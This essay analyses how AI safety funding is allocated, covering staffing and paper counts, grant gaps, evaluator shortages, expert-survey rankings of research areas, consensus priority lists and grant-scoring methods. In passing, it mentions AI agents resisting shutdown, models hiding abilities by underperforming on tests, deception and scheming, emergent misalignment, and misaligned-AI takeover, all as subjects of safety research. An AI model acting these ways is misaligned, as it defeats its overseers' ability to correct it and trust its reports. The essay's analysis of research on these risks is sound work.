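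The figures for AI companies depend mainly on what counts as safety. The headcount includes a total of 85 technical people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at the companies, "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour through further training. Much of that work also makes the product more pleasant to use. According to Arb Research, dedicated safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at the company with the largest share and less than 1% at the company with the smallest.

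### What a low count can mean

Counting papers would make iterative alignment look neglected. The review lists 43 outputs for iterative alignment, which has 500 or more people, and 18 for unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model), which has an estimated 10 to 50. The low count for iterative alignment more likely reflects secrecy than a lack of work, because companies have little reason to publish how they train their products. Evaluations of whether models could help make biological or chemical weapons have only six outputs, perhaps partly because publishing the details could be dangerous.

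The amount of work on corrigibility, meaning an AI system's acceptance of correction and shutdown, is harder to interpret. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* website lists six agendas that address the difficulty of achieving corrigibility, compared with 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values. Researchers may be neglecting corrigibility, or they may have looked and found nothing promising to try. The problem is unusually hard because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off.

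One way to tell these explanations apart is to offer money and see who applies, as the Corrigibility Research Fund did in 2026. According to Manifund, its first round drew more than 100 applicants and awarded $132,000 to eight of them. People are evidently willing to work on the subject if somebody pays them. But the fund would have to publish how good the other applications were to show whether it ran out of money or workable ideas first.

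The best-documented gap is in small grants, not in a research subject. The LTFF made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a new funding platform that would make grants of $5,000 to $50,000, a size its founders said big funders couldn't serve. The platform's $1 million round closed in July 2026 with 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, but the money covered only 33. If all 33 were endorsed, 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding those 58 at the average grant of about $30,000 would have cost about $1.8 million, or 0.1% of what the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

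Some of the 58 projects may still have found money elsewhere, including through Lightcone Commons, which imports applications from the platform. BlueDot has also become a large source of small grants. By November it had made 1,276, worth $9.15 million in total, nearly all in 2026, though some were for biosecurity. There was a gap in small grants in 2025, but it has probably narrowed since.

Coefficient Giving has money for some critical gaps but hasn't received good applications to fill them, Muehlhauser writes. His examples of projects that somebody should start show that publication counts are a poor way to find such gaps. One is to build and promote better tools for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The review lists 17 outputs on that subject, so a field can have plenty of papers and still lack an organisation that turns them into something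 companies use. Another example is a highly credible scorecard of AI companies' safety. At least three scorecards already exist, and Arb Research averages them in its own table. A new one still makes sense if companies and governments don't trust the existing ones enough to act on them, even though a count of projects would make it look like duplication.

### What a high count can mean

Sparse coding is the subject most likely to be crowded. Researchers use it to try to break a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can understand. The review lists 44 outputs on it, the most for any interpretability method. But in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using it on practical tasks, and said it would give this research lower priority. If other teams were pursuing the same uses, some of them would probably have done more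 good working on something else.

But it isn't conclusive, because one team's failure may not apply to other uses of the method, and some of the 44 outputs may be attempts to find out why it failed. To establish duplication, somebody would have to ask each team what it would have done if it had known the others' plans, because none of these databases records that.

Many researchers also worked on emergent misalignment, with better justification. Researchers had found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many unrelated ways. The review lists 17 outputs on this, including OpenAI's work on features inside a model that control the effect. The finding was surprising and affects how companies can safely train their models, so it was worth having several teams check and explain it.

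AI companies have also duplicated safety tests on purpose. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment evaluations on the other's models. In a table of outputs, an independent check like this looks the same as two teams accidentally doing the same work.

Several funders paying for one organisation isn't necessarily duplication either. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) records that the $143,000 that started Timaeus came from four regrantors, so none of them had to cover the budget alone. The extra money would have been wasteful only if Timaeus had already had all it could use. To detect overfunding, a donor needs to know an organisation's budget, its reserves and how quickly it can hire, as well as who its donors are.

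### Whether evaluators are scarcer than money

In his post, Muehlhauser argues that the field now has too few people who can decide how to spend its money well. He writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, and that most of this depends on a tiny number of advisers. He says a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that without the hire, this money would usually sit in an account for another year.

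The most common estimate is that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. It comes from a grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving in early 2026, who said he had low confidence in it and had spent 20 minutes on it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related positions would raise it to about 70 to 90. At least one later essay repeats the 30 to 60 range without mentioning how rough it was.

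Manifund's staff figures suggest that the range is plausible but perhaps a little low by now. The 140 staff in the table include operations and communications staff. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams. The table leaves out many part-time evaluators. SFF used twelve in 2026, Lightcone Commons has confirmed fifteen, and around 40 people can each approve fast SFF grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. Including part-time evaluators could considerably increase the number of decision-makers while adding far fewer full-time equivalents.

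If 30 to 60 evaluators had to allocate all $1.85 billion expected in 2026, each would be responsible for $31 million to $62 million. This average fits Muehlhauser's figure for a new grantmaker, but it doesn't show how much good one more evaluator would do. Some of the money goes to renewals that need little work. And if a good grant would otherwise be made a year late, an evaluator who prevents the delay adds a year of that project's work rather than the value of the whole grant.

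Commenters on the post raised stronger objections. One estimated that the field had about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If the average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would have about three organisations to look after, which does not seem like too many. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that what mattered was how many people could work on AI safety if funded. This is a better measure, but nobody has estimated it.

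Another commenter, who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, named five organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million. This raised the question of why Coefficient Giving hadn't already given them the money if it was so plentiful. Muehlhauser gave several general reasons without discussing the five. An organisation might want other donors, or its extra work might not meet Coefficient Giving's bar. Staff also might not have had time to check a new request or reach a renewal in the queue. Only the lack of staff time supports the claim that evaluators are scarce. An organisation that needs a second donor would still be short of money if Coefficient Giving hired more evaluators.

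The former grantmaker's experience is more direct evidence. He regularly saw proposals that might have met the bar get rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving also closed a call for proposals to free up staff for active grantmaking, which Muehlhauser says takes far more staff time per dollar than responding to applications.

The value of another evaluator depends largely on how well active grantmaking works. One commenter argued that with plenty of money and few strong applicants, grantmakers might do more good by working on projects themselves, and said he had seen no evidence to justify much confidence in creating new grantees. Coefficient Giving's staff often mention MATS, a research training programme that began as a side project with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and now takes around 100 people at a time. But the people behind MATS already had the idea,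 and a funder will naturally remember its successes. It would be fairer to track every project Coefficient Giving helped create, including the ones that failed.

Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because it had too few applications, but a commenter later posted a rejection email saying that more than 1,500 people had applied. These accounts can both be true if few applicants had the right skills, and Muehlhauser explained that managers' limited time restricted how many inexperienced people he could take on. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* similarly warns that there is no well-developed training route and that it is hard to get hired without both AI safety knowledge and professional experience. Still, a funder with 1,500 applicants could test the best of those it rejects by giving them small budgets. According to Manifund, BlueDot has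 the equivalent of only one person working on its small grants, which suggests that simple decisions need few staff.

By autumn 2026, few of the funders were advertising for evaluators. Coefficient Giving's careers page listed no open roles on 15 October, and Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis had none on 1 November, though all four accepted expressions of interest. SFF was looking for engineers and a product manager. The OpenAI Foundation was the clearest exception, with 15 vacancies, including a programme officer for AI model safety. The shortage may have eased since Muehlhauser wrote in May, or funders may already have as many new people as their managers can train.

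Funders also recruit from one another, which shifts the shortage from one funder to another. Michael Belinsky, who led AI safety grantmaking at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences hadn't named a successor or announced any winners from two calls for proposals whose decisions were due that summer. His departure may not have caused the delay, but a small team can depend heavily on one person.

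### The money still to come

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new funder in the table and one of the hardest to assess. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but it had published no list of them by November. Manifund extrapolated its estimate of $250 million from that announcement and from the foundation's plan to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes within a year. The AI resilience programme also covers biological defences, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of its budget will pay for what most people in the field call AI safety.

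The headline sums also include money that has been promised but not yet paid. According to September 2026 reporting cited by Manifund, the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and had paid out nearly $200 million. Other funders know what to expect once a commitment is announced, but researchers can't hire anyone with it until the money arrives. The foundation had publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team, so other funders can't easily find out what it will cover.

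Donations from Anthropic's staff are even harder to predict. None of the thirteen funders in the table exists specifically to distribute them. Muehlhauser's figure of tens of billions can't be used as an estimate, because it combines grants with investments and covers what dozens of philanthropists hope to spend over several years. Much of the staff's wealth is in company shares, so the amount AI safety receives depends on when they can sell, the share price, how much they give and which causes they choose. For example, if staff sold $10 billion of shares and gave a tenth of the proceeds to AI safety within a year, their donations would match everything Coefficient Giving expects to spend in 2026. The same sum given over ten years would add $100 million a year, about as much as Astralis.

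Some organisations won't be able to accept any donations that come from Anthropic's employees. Astralis takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. To protect the independence of its policy work, Coefficient Giving by default gives any stake it acquires by investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. If Anthropic's employees fund much of the field's other work, funders such as Good Ventures could do more good by keeping their own money for watchdogs and other groups that have to refuse such donations.

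## Expert surveys and consensus lists of research priorities

Counts of people and papers show where researchers are working, but funders also need to know where more work would do the most good. One way to find out is to ask researchers, as O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) did in *Expert Survey* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They describe the result as the first comprehensive ranking of technical research areas in AI safety and security.

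### How the survey scored 105 areas

O'Brien and colleagues started from a 2024 review of open problems by Usman Anwar and others, consulted about 15 experts, and divided the field into 105 areas under 20 headings. They invited 515 researchers, mainly the first authors of papers that they had picked as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people answered. Each person chose the headings they knew about and rated the areas under them from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements:

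- *Importance*: solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage.
- *Tractability*: an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

The survey's "promise" score is the average importance rating multiplied by the average tractability rating, so the maximum is 25. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. The table shows the top and bottom five, with the number of ratings in brackets.

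| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Automated tools for supervising AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
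| 5 | Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 72 | Applying control theory to AI safety | 3.09 (11) | 2.60 (10) | 8.04 |
| 73 | Preventing people from copying a model through its answers | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) | 8.00 |
| 74 | Why very large networks generalise well ("double descent") | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Hidden biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
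| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds a solution | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Respondents preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. They also gave high scores to work on interactions between AI agents, and every area under that heading came in the top 30.

The top-ranked area shows how easily the exact order could change. All three people who rated its importance gave it 5, and four people rated its tractability at an average of 4.25, for a score of 21.25 (5 × 4.25). At least one person therefore rated tractability but not importance. If that person had given importance a neutral 3, the average would have fallen to 4.5 and the score to 19.1, a tie for fourth place. A rating of 2 would have put the area in a tie for eighth. One respondent also worried that this research would advance dangerous capabilities and so cancel out its safety benefits. The formula can't represent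 that kind of harm because the lowest possible score is 1.

Averages of only a few ratings are more likely to be extreme, which may explain why so many areas at both ends of the ranking had few ratings. Six of the top ten areas had four or fewer ratings for importance. Three people rated each of the bottom three areas, probably the same three, since those areas share a heading.

Even the area with the most answers is hard to rank precisely. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden abilities, such as those a model conceals by deliberately doing badly on a test. They agreed closely, and the area came sixth with a score of 18.59. But if they were a random sample of experts, the 95% margin of error would still be about 1.6 points either way, which covers every score from third place to sixteenth.

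The scores also don't show how much respondents disagreed. Respondents were most divided over AI systems designed so that engineers can verify their safety. The twelve tractability ratings for that area had a variance of 2.97, compared with 0.20 for hidden abilities. If half of the twelve had answered 1 and half had answered 5, the variance would have been about 4.4. The area scored 13.06, the same as hardening the interfaces that give access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Yet all four people who rated the importance of interface hardening thought it important, and its score is low only because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A funder with $100 million should treat these two areas very differently. O'Brien and colleagues list such security work separately, as a candidate for larger programmes lasting two to five years.

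The published list of the fifteen most promising areas also contains a mistake. All fifteen were supposed to average at least 4 on both questions, but two don't, and two areas that do are missing.

### Who rated what

The survey mostly asked people to rate their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues invited researchers who had published in each area and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew. This was sensible because a specialist in hardware security has little basis for judging an interpretability method. But each area therefore had different judges, and an area could rise in the ranking because its judges were generous. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how far people favoured their own work. O'Brien and colleagues were encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but we would expect that from people rating the subjects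 they had chosen to study.

Respondents' loyalty to their own subjects can't explain the whole ranking, though. The few people who rated the theory of deep learning gave it some of the lowest scores in the survey, even though they had chosen it as an area they knew. The broad preference for testing over theory is therefore more believable than the order of the top five.

The 29 unranked areas may still be important. They include everything under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, which went unranked because too few people rated those areas. They also include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, and methods for preventing AI from concentrating power. Respondents suggested another 16 research directions that weren't among the 105.

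### What the scores leave out

Neither question covered how much work was already under way. The tractability question was about *additional* money, so respondents could give a crowded area a lower score, but they had to guess how crowded it was. The importance question was about solving the whole problem, which is closer to total value than to marginal value. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that tests for dangerous capabilities were underfunded. In the same year, evaluations and attempts to make models misbehave made up about a quarter of the outputs that Arb Research counted. Tests for dangerous capabilities could still have been underfunded, particularly as Arb Research listed only six outputs on biological and chemical weapons, but the survey scores can't establish whether they were.

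An agreement scale also can't show large differences between solutions' effects. Someone could strongly agree that two solutions would each reduce severe harm "significantly", even if they expected one to prevent half of it and the other a twentieth.

Most of the areas are also too broad to fund. The fourth-ranked area covers any automated tool for tracking what AI agents do, which could mean a student's $20,000 dataset or a monitoring service for banks that costs millions. A good project in the area ranked 40th could easily be worth more than a poor one in the area ranked fourth, so a funder can use the ranking to decide where to look but still has to judge the applications.

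### Consensus by editing

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out at about the same time as the survey, but its contributors chose priorities by editing a shared text. A committee of eight researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, drafted it from the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen existing agendas, such as those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They sent the draft to participants in a conference on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it, then revised it over several rounds of comments.

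The Consensus divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. These areas roughly follow the life of an AI system, and the document does not rank them or the topics within them. A topic's inclusion suggests that researchers from competing companies and countries accept it as worthwhile, but the document gives funders little help in choosing between topics.

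The method partly explains this. A committee can satisfy a contributor by adding a topic, but ranking the topics would mean telling some contributors that their work mattered less.

The Consensus identifies "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors lose little by sharing what they learn. It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information. In AI, such areas include risk thresholds and some verification methods. Identifying these areas may be more useful for coordination than a ranking, because it shows which work companies could do once and share.

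*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which followed a second meeting in May 2026, is more selective. It makes societal resilience, meaning preparation for failures and misuse, a separate group because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It also picks out the most urgent research in each of seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control, but doesn't rank the areas. For child safety, it reports that the science is comparatively mature and that the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption. A funder could reasonably conclude that getting companies to use existing detection methods would do more good than developing another one.

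### Other lists from 2026

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. It gives one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness, which takes account of how much others are already doing in each area. A national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI ranked first for importance, and a shared hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness. According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), work in many of the most important areas is also among the hardest to carry out.

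Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and standards for that kind of testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND, the research organisation behind much of the paper, asked independent reviewers to check whether the conflict had influenced the work. Readers can therefore allow for it, which they can't do with an anonymous survey.

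In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk rated whether the field should give each subject more or fewer resources than it does now, from −2 for much less to +2 for much more. The average rating was +0.78 for the danger of people using AI to seize power, and −0.14 for takeover by a misaligned AI. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on the risk from misaligned AI, and those who expected this later leaned towards spending less. Respondents also chose up to three subfields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy led, and only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14.

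This question was closer to what a funder needs to know, but one critic suspected that some people had imagined dividing a fixed budget while others had imagined a growing one. He also complained that the invitees shared an outlook and had received memos promoting the subject that ranked first. An organiser replied that many invitees had probably answered before reading the memos.

Government institutes have reached some agreement on a narrower question, how to evaluate AI. Their international network has ten members, including the US, the UK, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to a UK government press release. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported a preliminary consensus on automated evaluations.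 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noted that members still had no settled way to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. Shared methods make different teams' results easier to compare, but they aren't a basis for choosing which risks to study.

| List | People consulted | What it ranks | Whether it considers existing work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS survey, 2025 | 53 | 76 technical areas | Only by asking about additional money |
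| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | More than 100 each time | Nothing, though the 2026 edition picks out urgent topics | Partly, in 2026 |
| Leaders' survey, 2026 | 59 | Risks and subfields, including policy | Yes, by asking about the current margin |
| AI security agenda, 2026 | More than 20 | Areas of AI security | Yes, for cost-effectiveness |

### Where the lists agree and conflict

The technical lists overlap most on evaluations and AI agents. The survey ranked tests for dangerous abilities near the top, and the 2026 Consensus recommends harder cyber evaluations and better measurement of how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Both also recommend more research on groups of agents, and Gekker and colleagues rank permissions for agents third in importance.

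Some apparent conflicts come from the scoring. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs, ranked fourth for importance in the security agenda but only 23rd overall in the survey. It tied for seventh in the survey on importance alone, but doubts about tractability lowered its overall rank. The difference over formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system has some property, is harder to explain. It ranked ninth for importance in the security agenda and 54th overall in the survey, where its importance rating was a middling 3.82. Gekker and colleagues consulted many security specialists and meant proofs about security in particular, which probably explains some of the gap.

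The largest conflict is over whether technical research should be the priority. The IAPS survey and both editions of the Consensus exclude policy research, so they can't show whether the next $10 million would do more good if spent on technical research or on campaigning for better laws. The leaders who met in February could choose either, and mostly preferred policy and advocacy. A separate review of 34 areas also found that too few people were working to get governments and companies to adopt existing recommendations. These results are weak evidence against technical research, but a good reason not to treat a technical ranking as a ranking of the whole field.

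Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share people and sources. All eight people who planned the 2025 Consensus sat on the steering committee for 2026, and Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann helped coordinate the writing of both. The IAPS survey took its initial categories from Anwar's review, which was also a source for the 2025 Consensus. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, contributed to the 2025 Consensus, co-wrote the security agenda and advised on the survey. Experienced people will naturally be invited to work on several such projects, but a funder who finds the same topic on three lists shouldn't count it as three independent opinions.

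### Coordination without authority

Nobody has to follow these lists, but a public list can still coordinate people because each reader can expect others to have read it and can plan on some of them acting on it. If ten researchers received the same advice privately, none of them would know that the other nine were considering it too.

This works best when people benefit from making the same choice. For example, a laboratory that wants others to understand its test results has a reason to use the same format they do. A list can also help start research that needs a critical mass of researchers. In Kitcher's example, a laboratory director moves enough chemists at once, but a list could do the same if enough readers trusted one another to act on it.

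Lists are less useful when people need to make different choices from one another. The imaginary foundations Alder and Birch already agreed on the best project, so seeing it at the top of a public list would not help them decide whose turn it was to pay. A useful list would also give readers a way to divide the work. O'Brien and colleagues partly do this by separating areas that suit less than $10 million over two years from security programmes that need more money and time. A small fund and a government could each see which recommendations were meant for them, but two small funds would still have to talk to each other about who funds what.

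It helps if funders help write the list. Michael Belinsky, then at Schmidt Sciences, contributed to the 2025 Consensus, and Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor, to the 2026 edition. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) has brought researchers and funders together to write a roadmap on AI and cyber defence, with first results due in November 2026. Funders who take part learn what the other funders have heard, and can discuss who will pay for what before the list comes out.

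### When everyone moves at once

A list of neglected areas can become outdated because readers act on it. Suppose an area needs ten more researchers, three readers move into it each month, and they keep coming until a new edition shows that it is full. With monthly editions, 12 people will have moved by then. With quarterly editions, 18 will have moved, because the first update shows nine arrivals and one place left. With yearly editions, 36 will have moved, and 26 of them might have done more good elsewhere.

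Established researchers probably won't change subjects this readily, given how much it took to get the biomedical scientists Myers studied to do so. Students and newcomers have less to give up, so a list is more likely to lead too many of them to choose the same subject. Funders can also change direction quickly, and several could launch calls for the same neglected subject in the same month.

The existing lists change slowly. More than a year passed between the two editions of the Consensus. The IAPS survey took about seven months from first consultations to publication, and by then new reasoning models had raised problems it didn't cover. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a continuously updated version.

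Frequent updates would need better staffing figures. Papers appear too late to track staffing, so a register would have to count people when they accept a job or grant, and preferably when they first plan to move. The figures would also need to be fairly precise. Arb Research's estimate of 10 to 50 people for a subject such as unlearning is too wide to show whether ten vacancies have been filled.

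Even perfect staffing figures wouldn't produce the best division of work. The ten researchers who shared credit for solving problems A and B knew where everyone was working, and nine still chose A. Staffing figures can keep a twentieth person from joining an area that needed ten, but a funder may still have to pay the first person to enter an area where the work earns little money or credit.

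## Attempts to score and rank individual AI safety projects

Once a funder has settled on an area, they still need some way to score the individual applications in it.

### What an extra dollar does

Effective altruists, who give much of the field's money, usually compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. With units attached, the three terms multiply to the good done per extra dollar:

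(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first term is importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 10 units of good, that a 1% increase in resources solves 0.05% of the problem, and that funders already spend $2 million on it. An extra $100,000 is a 5% increase, so it does 10 × 0.05 × 5 = 2.5 units of good. If funders were already spending $20 million, the same $100,000 would be a 0.5% increase, so it would do 0.25 units.

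Neglectedness can look like an independent reason to fund something, but the algebra shows otherwise. Let V be the value of solving the whole problem, R the money already spent on it, and S(R) the share of it that this money solves. The formula is then

V × [R × S′(R)] × (1/R) = V × S′(R)

The Rs cancel, so anyone who can estimate directly what the next dollar will achieve doesn't need the third term. The IAPS survey's tractability ratings were already about extra money, so multiplying them by a neglectedness rating would count crowding twice.

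The formula also fails when a project has no resources, because R is zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If a project needs a critical mass of people, as in Kitcher's second model, the first dollar may achieve nothing. The common assumption that tractability stays about the same as spending changes instead makes that dollar look enormously valuable.

### Why a ranked list misleads

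Scoring whole projects causes a different problem. Suppose a funder has $200,000 and two applications.

| Project | Good done by the first $100,000 | Good done by the second $100,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 11 |

If the funder ranks the projects by total value, A comes first and gets the whole $200,000, which does 12 units of good. Giving A and B $100,000 each does 16. The funder should instead rank the four possible $100,000 payments separately, which places both payments to B above the second payment to A.

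The right order also depends on what other funders have given. If somebody else has already given A its first $100,000, the best use of the whole $200,000 is B. A new grant from another funder can therefore make a published ranking wrong, even if the projects themselves have not changed.

Ranking payments works only if each payment to a project does less good than the previous one. If project C needs $200,000 to do much good, its first $100,000 might do 1 unit of good and its second 17. C's first payment would then rank last, but funding C in full would do 18 units of good, more than splitting the same money between A and B.

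Grantmakers often use rougher methods. In a discussion of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), one of its managers said they compared applications directly more often than they estimated cost-effectiveness. The manager has a rough idea of a "breakeven" grant, one that is only just worth making. If an application costs three times as much, the manager might ask whether five grants like it would be better than fifteen breakeven ones. This comparison accounts for cost, but not for whether the applicant could do most of the work with a third of the money.

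The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which some of the same managers run, scores applications from −5 to +5 and approves those that average more than about 2.5 to 3, according to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*. An average can hide one scorer's view that a project would do harm. For example, scores of 5, 5 and −2 have the same average as 3, 3 and 2. The fund also values what a grant will teach it, which the basic formula has no term for. When other funders were sceptical, its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, partly to find out whether such videos could work.

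Donors can learn about marginal value without seeing scores. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of applications that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, and told donors that more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) comes with a website where donors can sort organisations by mission, funding needed or his confidence in them. He highlights the ones he trusts most with "straightforward modest donations", but his confidence in an organisation's next $10,000 is weak evidence about the value of its next $10 million.

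### Six people compare nine grants

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, tested whether people could quantify such comparisons. He asked six researchers, whose judgement he trusted, to estimate the counterfactual value of each of the nine AI safety grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made in 2018, given how the grant had turned out.

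The raters first used an app that showed them two grants at a time. They said how many times more valuable one was than the other, usually as a range. The app then fitted all the answers to a single scale, though they could be inconsistent. One rater's answers put the value of a $1.1 million fellowship programme at about 657 times that of a $100,000 grant for machine-learning security research at Stanford. The fellowship cost 11 times as much, so its implied value per dollar was about 58 times as high.

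In the second method, the raters sorted the grants into groups and compared each grant with a reference grant in its group. They then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. One rater guessed that a year of his work reduced existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) by 0.03%.

Five people used both methods, which gave 45 pairs of estimates by the same person for the same grant. Each estimate was a range that the rater was supposed to be 90% sure contained the true value. In 19 of the 45 pairs, the two ranges didn't overlap. The most consistent rater had one such pair, and the least consistent had six out of nine.

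In 42% of pairs, the two ranges didn't overlap, which is too many if each range had a 90% chance of containing the truth. Both ranges would then contain it at least 80% of the time, and two ranges that both contain the truth must overlap, so at most 20% of pairs should fail to overlap. Sempere also thought the ranges were too narrow. He suspected that some raters had estimated each grant's average value over all the ways it could have gone, because he hadn't made clear whether he wanted that average.

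About a month later, the raters discussed the grants for an hour and divided roughly 100 units of value among them. Their ranges now mostly overlapped, which Sempere considered weak evidence of accuracy. But ranges can overlap even when raters disagree widely. For a grant to Oxford University for GovAI's research on the global politics of AI, one rater's range was −16 to 54, another's was 48 to 90 and a third's was 0.1 to 1,000. The first two overlap only between 48 and 54, and the third is so wide that it would overlap with almost any other. The raters may also have deferred to whoever sounded best informed. Sempere notes that a second group working separately would have been a better check.

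Many of the raters agreed that one grant had most of the value. Before the discussion, one rater gave GovAI 71% of the total and the next grant 21%, which left 8% for the other seven. GovAI received about a tenth of the money, so on this estimate it did about twenty times as much good per dollar as the other eight grants combined.

If value is this concentrated, carefully ranking average projects is a poor use of time. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* gives an example in which moving $1 million from a project that is just worth funding to one ten times as good gains the equivalent of $9 million. Moving it to a project only 1.5 times as good gains $500,000. But a grantmaker may have to search for a very long time to find a project ten times as good, and may not recognise it. Two raters who disagree by a factor of ten about the same grant can't reliably tell such a project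 from one that is 1.5 times as good.

The whole exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant. Sempere hoped practice could reduce this to about one hour. He recommends quick relative estimates for minor decisions and for finding where people disagree. For larger decisions, he prefers a model of how the project is supposed to have its effect.

### A cost-effectiveness model and the guess behind it

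Sempere's own example models GovAI. In 2022, its founder, Allan Dafoe, was head of long-term strategy and governance at Google DeepMind, so GovAI might have improved DeepMind's decisions if DeepMind was the company that built artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). Sempere multiplied the chance of that by GovAI's effect on the outcome. He gave each input first as a single number and then as a 90% range. The last column of the table, which isn't in his post, shows how much each input contributes to the answer's uncertainty, measured as its share of the variance of the answer's logarithm.

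| Input | Single number | Range | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% | 33% |
| Chance that it is built in Britain, if so | 30% | 10% to 50% | 7% |
| Chance that DeepMind builds it, if so | 90% | 80% to 100% | 0.1% |
| GovAI's increase in the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points | 60% |

Most of the uncertainty comes from the last input, which has the least evidence. Sempere says that his 5 points rest mostly on Dafoe's job and that the method is very crude. The date of AGI matters second most. Someone who now thinks AGI before 2030 is 48% likely would rate GovAI as four times as valuable, even without having learned anything about GovAI.

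The published answers also contain arithmetic errors. The single-number estimates multiply to a 0.162% reduction in existential risk, but Sempere reports 0.081%, the result of multiplying again by the 50% chance that things would have gone well anyway. With the ranges, he reports an average of 0.52%, but the average is about 0.06% if the inputs are independent. Readers can find these mistakes because the model is explicit, whereas they couldn't check the arithmetic behind a rater's bare claim that GovAI deserves 71 points out of 100.

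The conclusion that GovAI was worth funding still holds. Sempere cites an estimate that funders should be willing to pay $100 million to $1 billion for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. On the single-number version of the model, GovAI would be worth at least $32 million even if it improved the odds by only 0.1 points, and the Oxford grant was $429,770. But if reducing risk is worth that much, almost any project with a small chance of influencing a leading AI company would be worth funding too. To rank two such projects, a funder needs to know how much more one would improve the odds than the other, and the model takes that as an input rather than estimating it.

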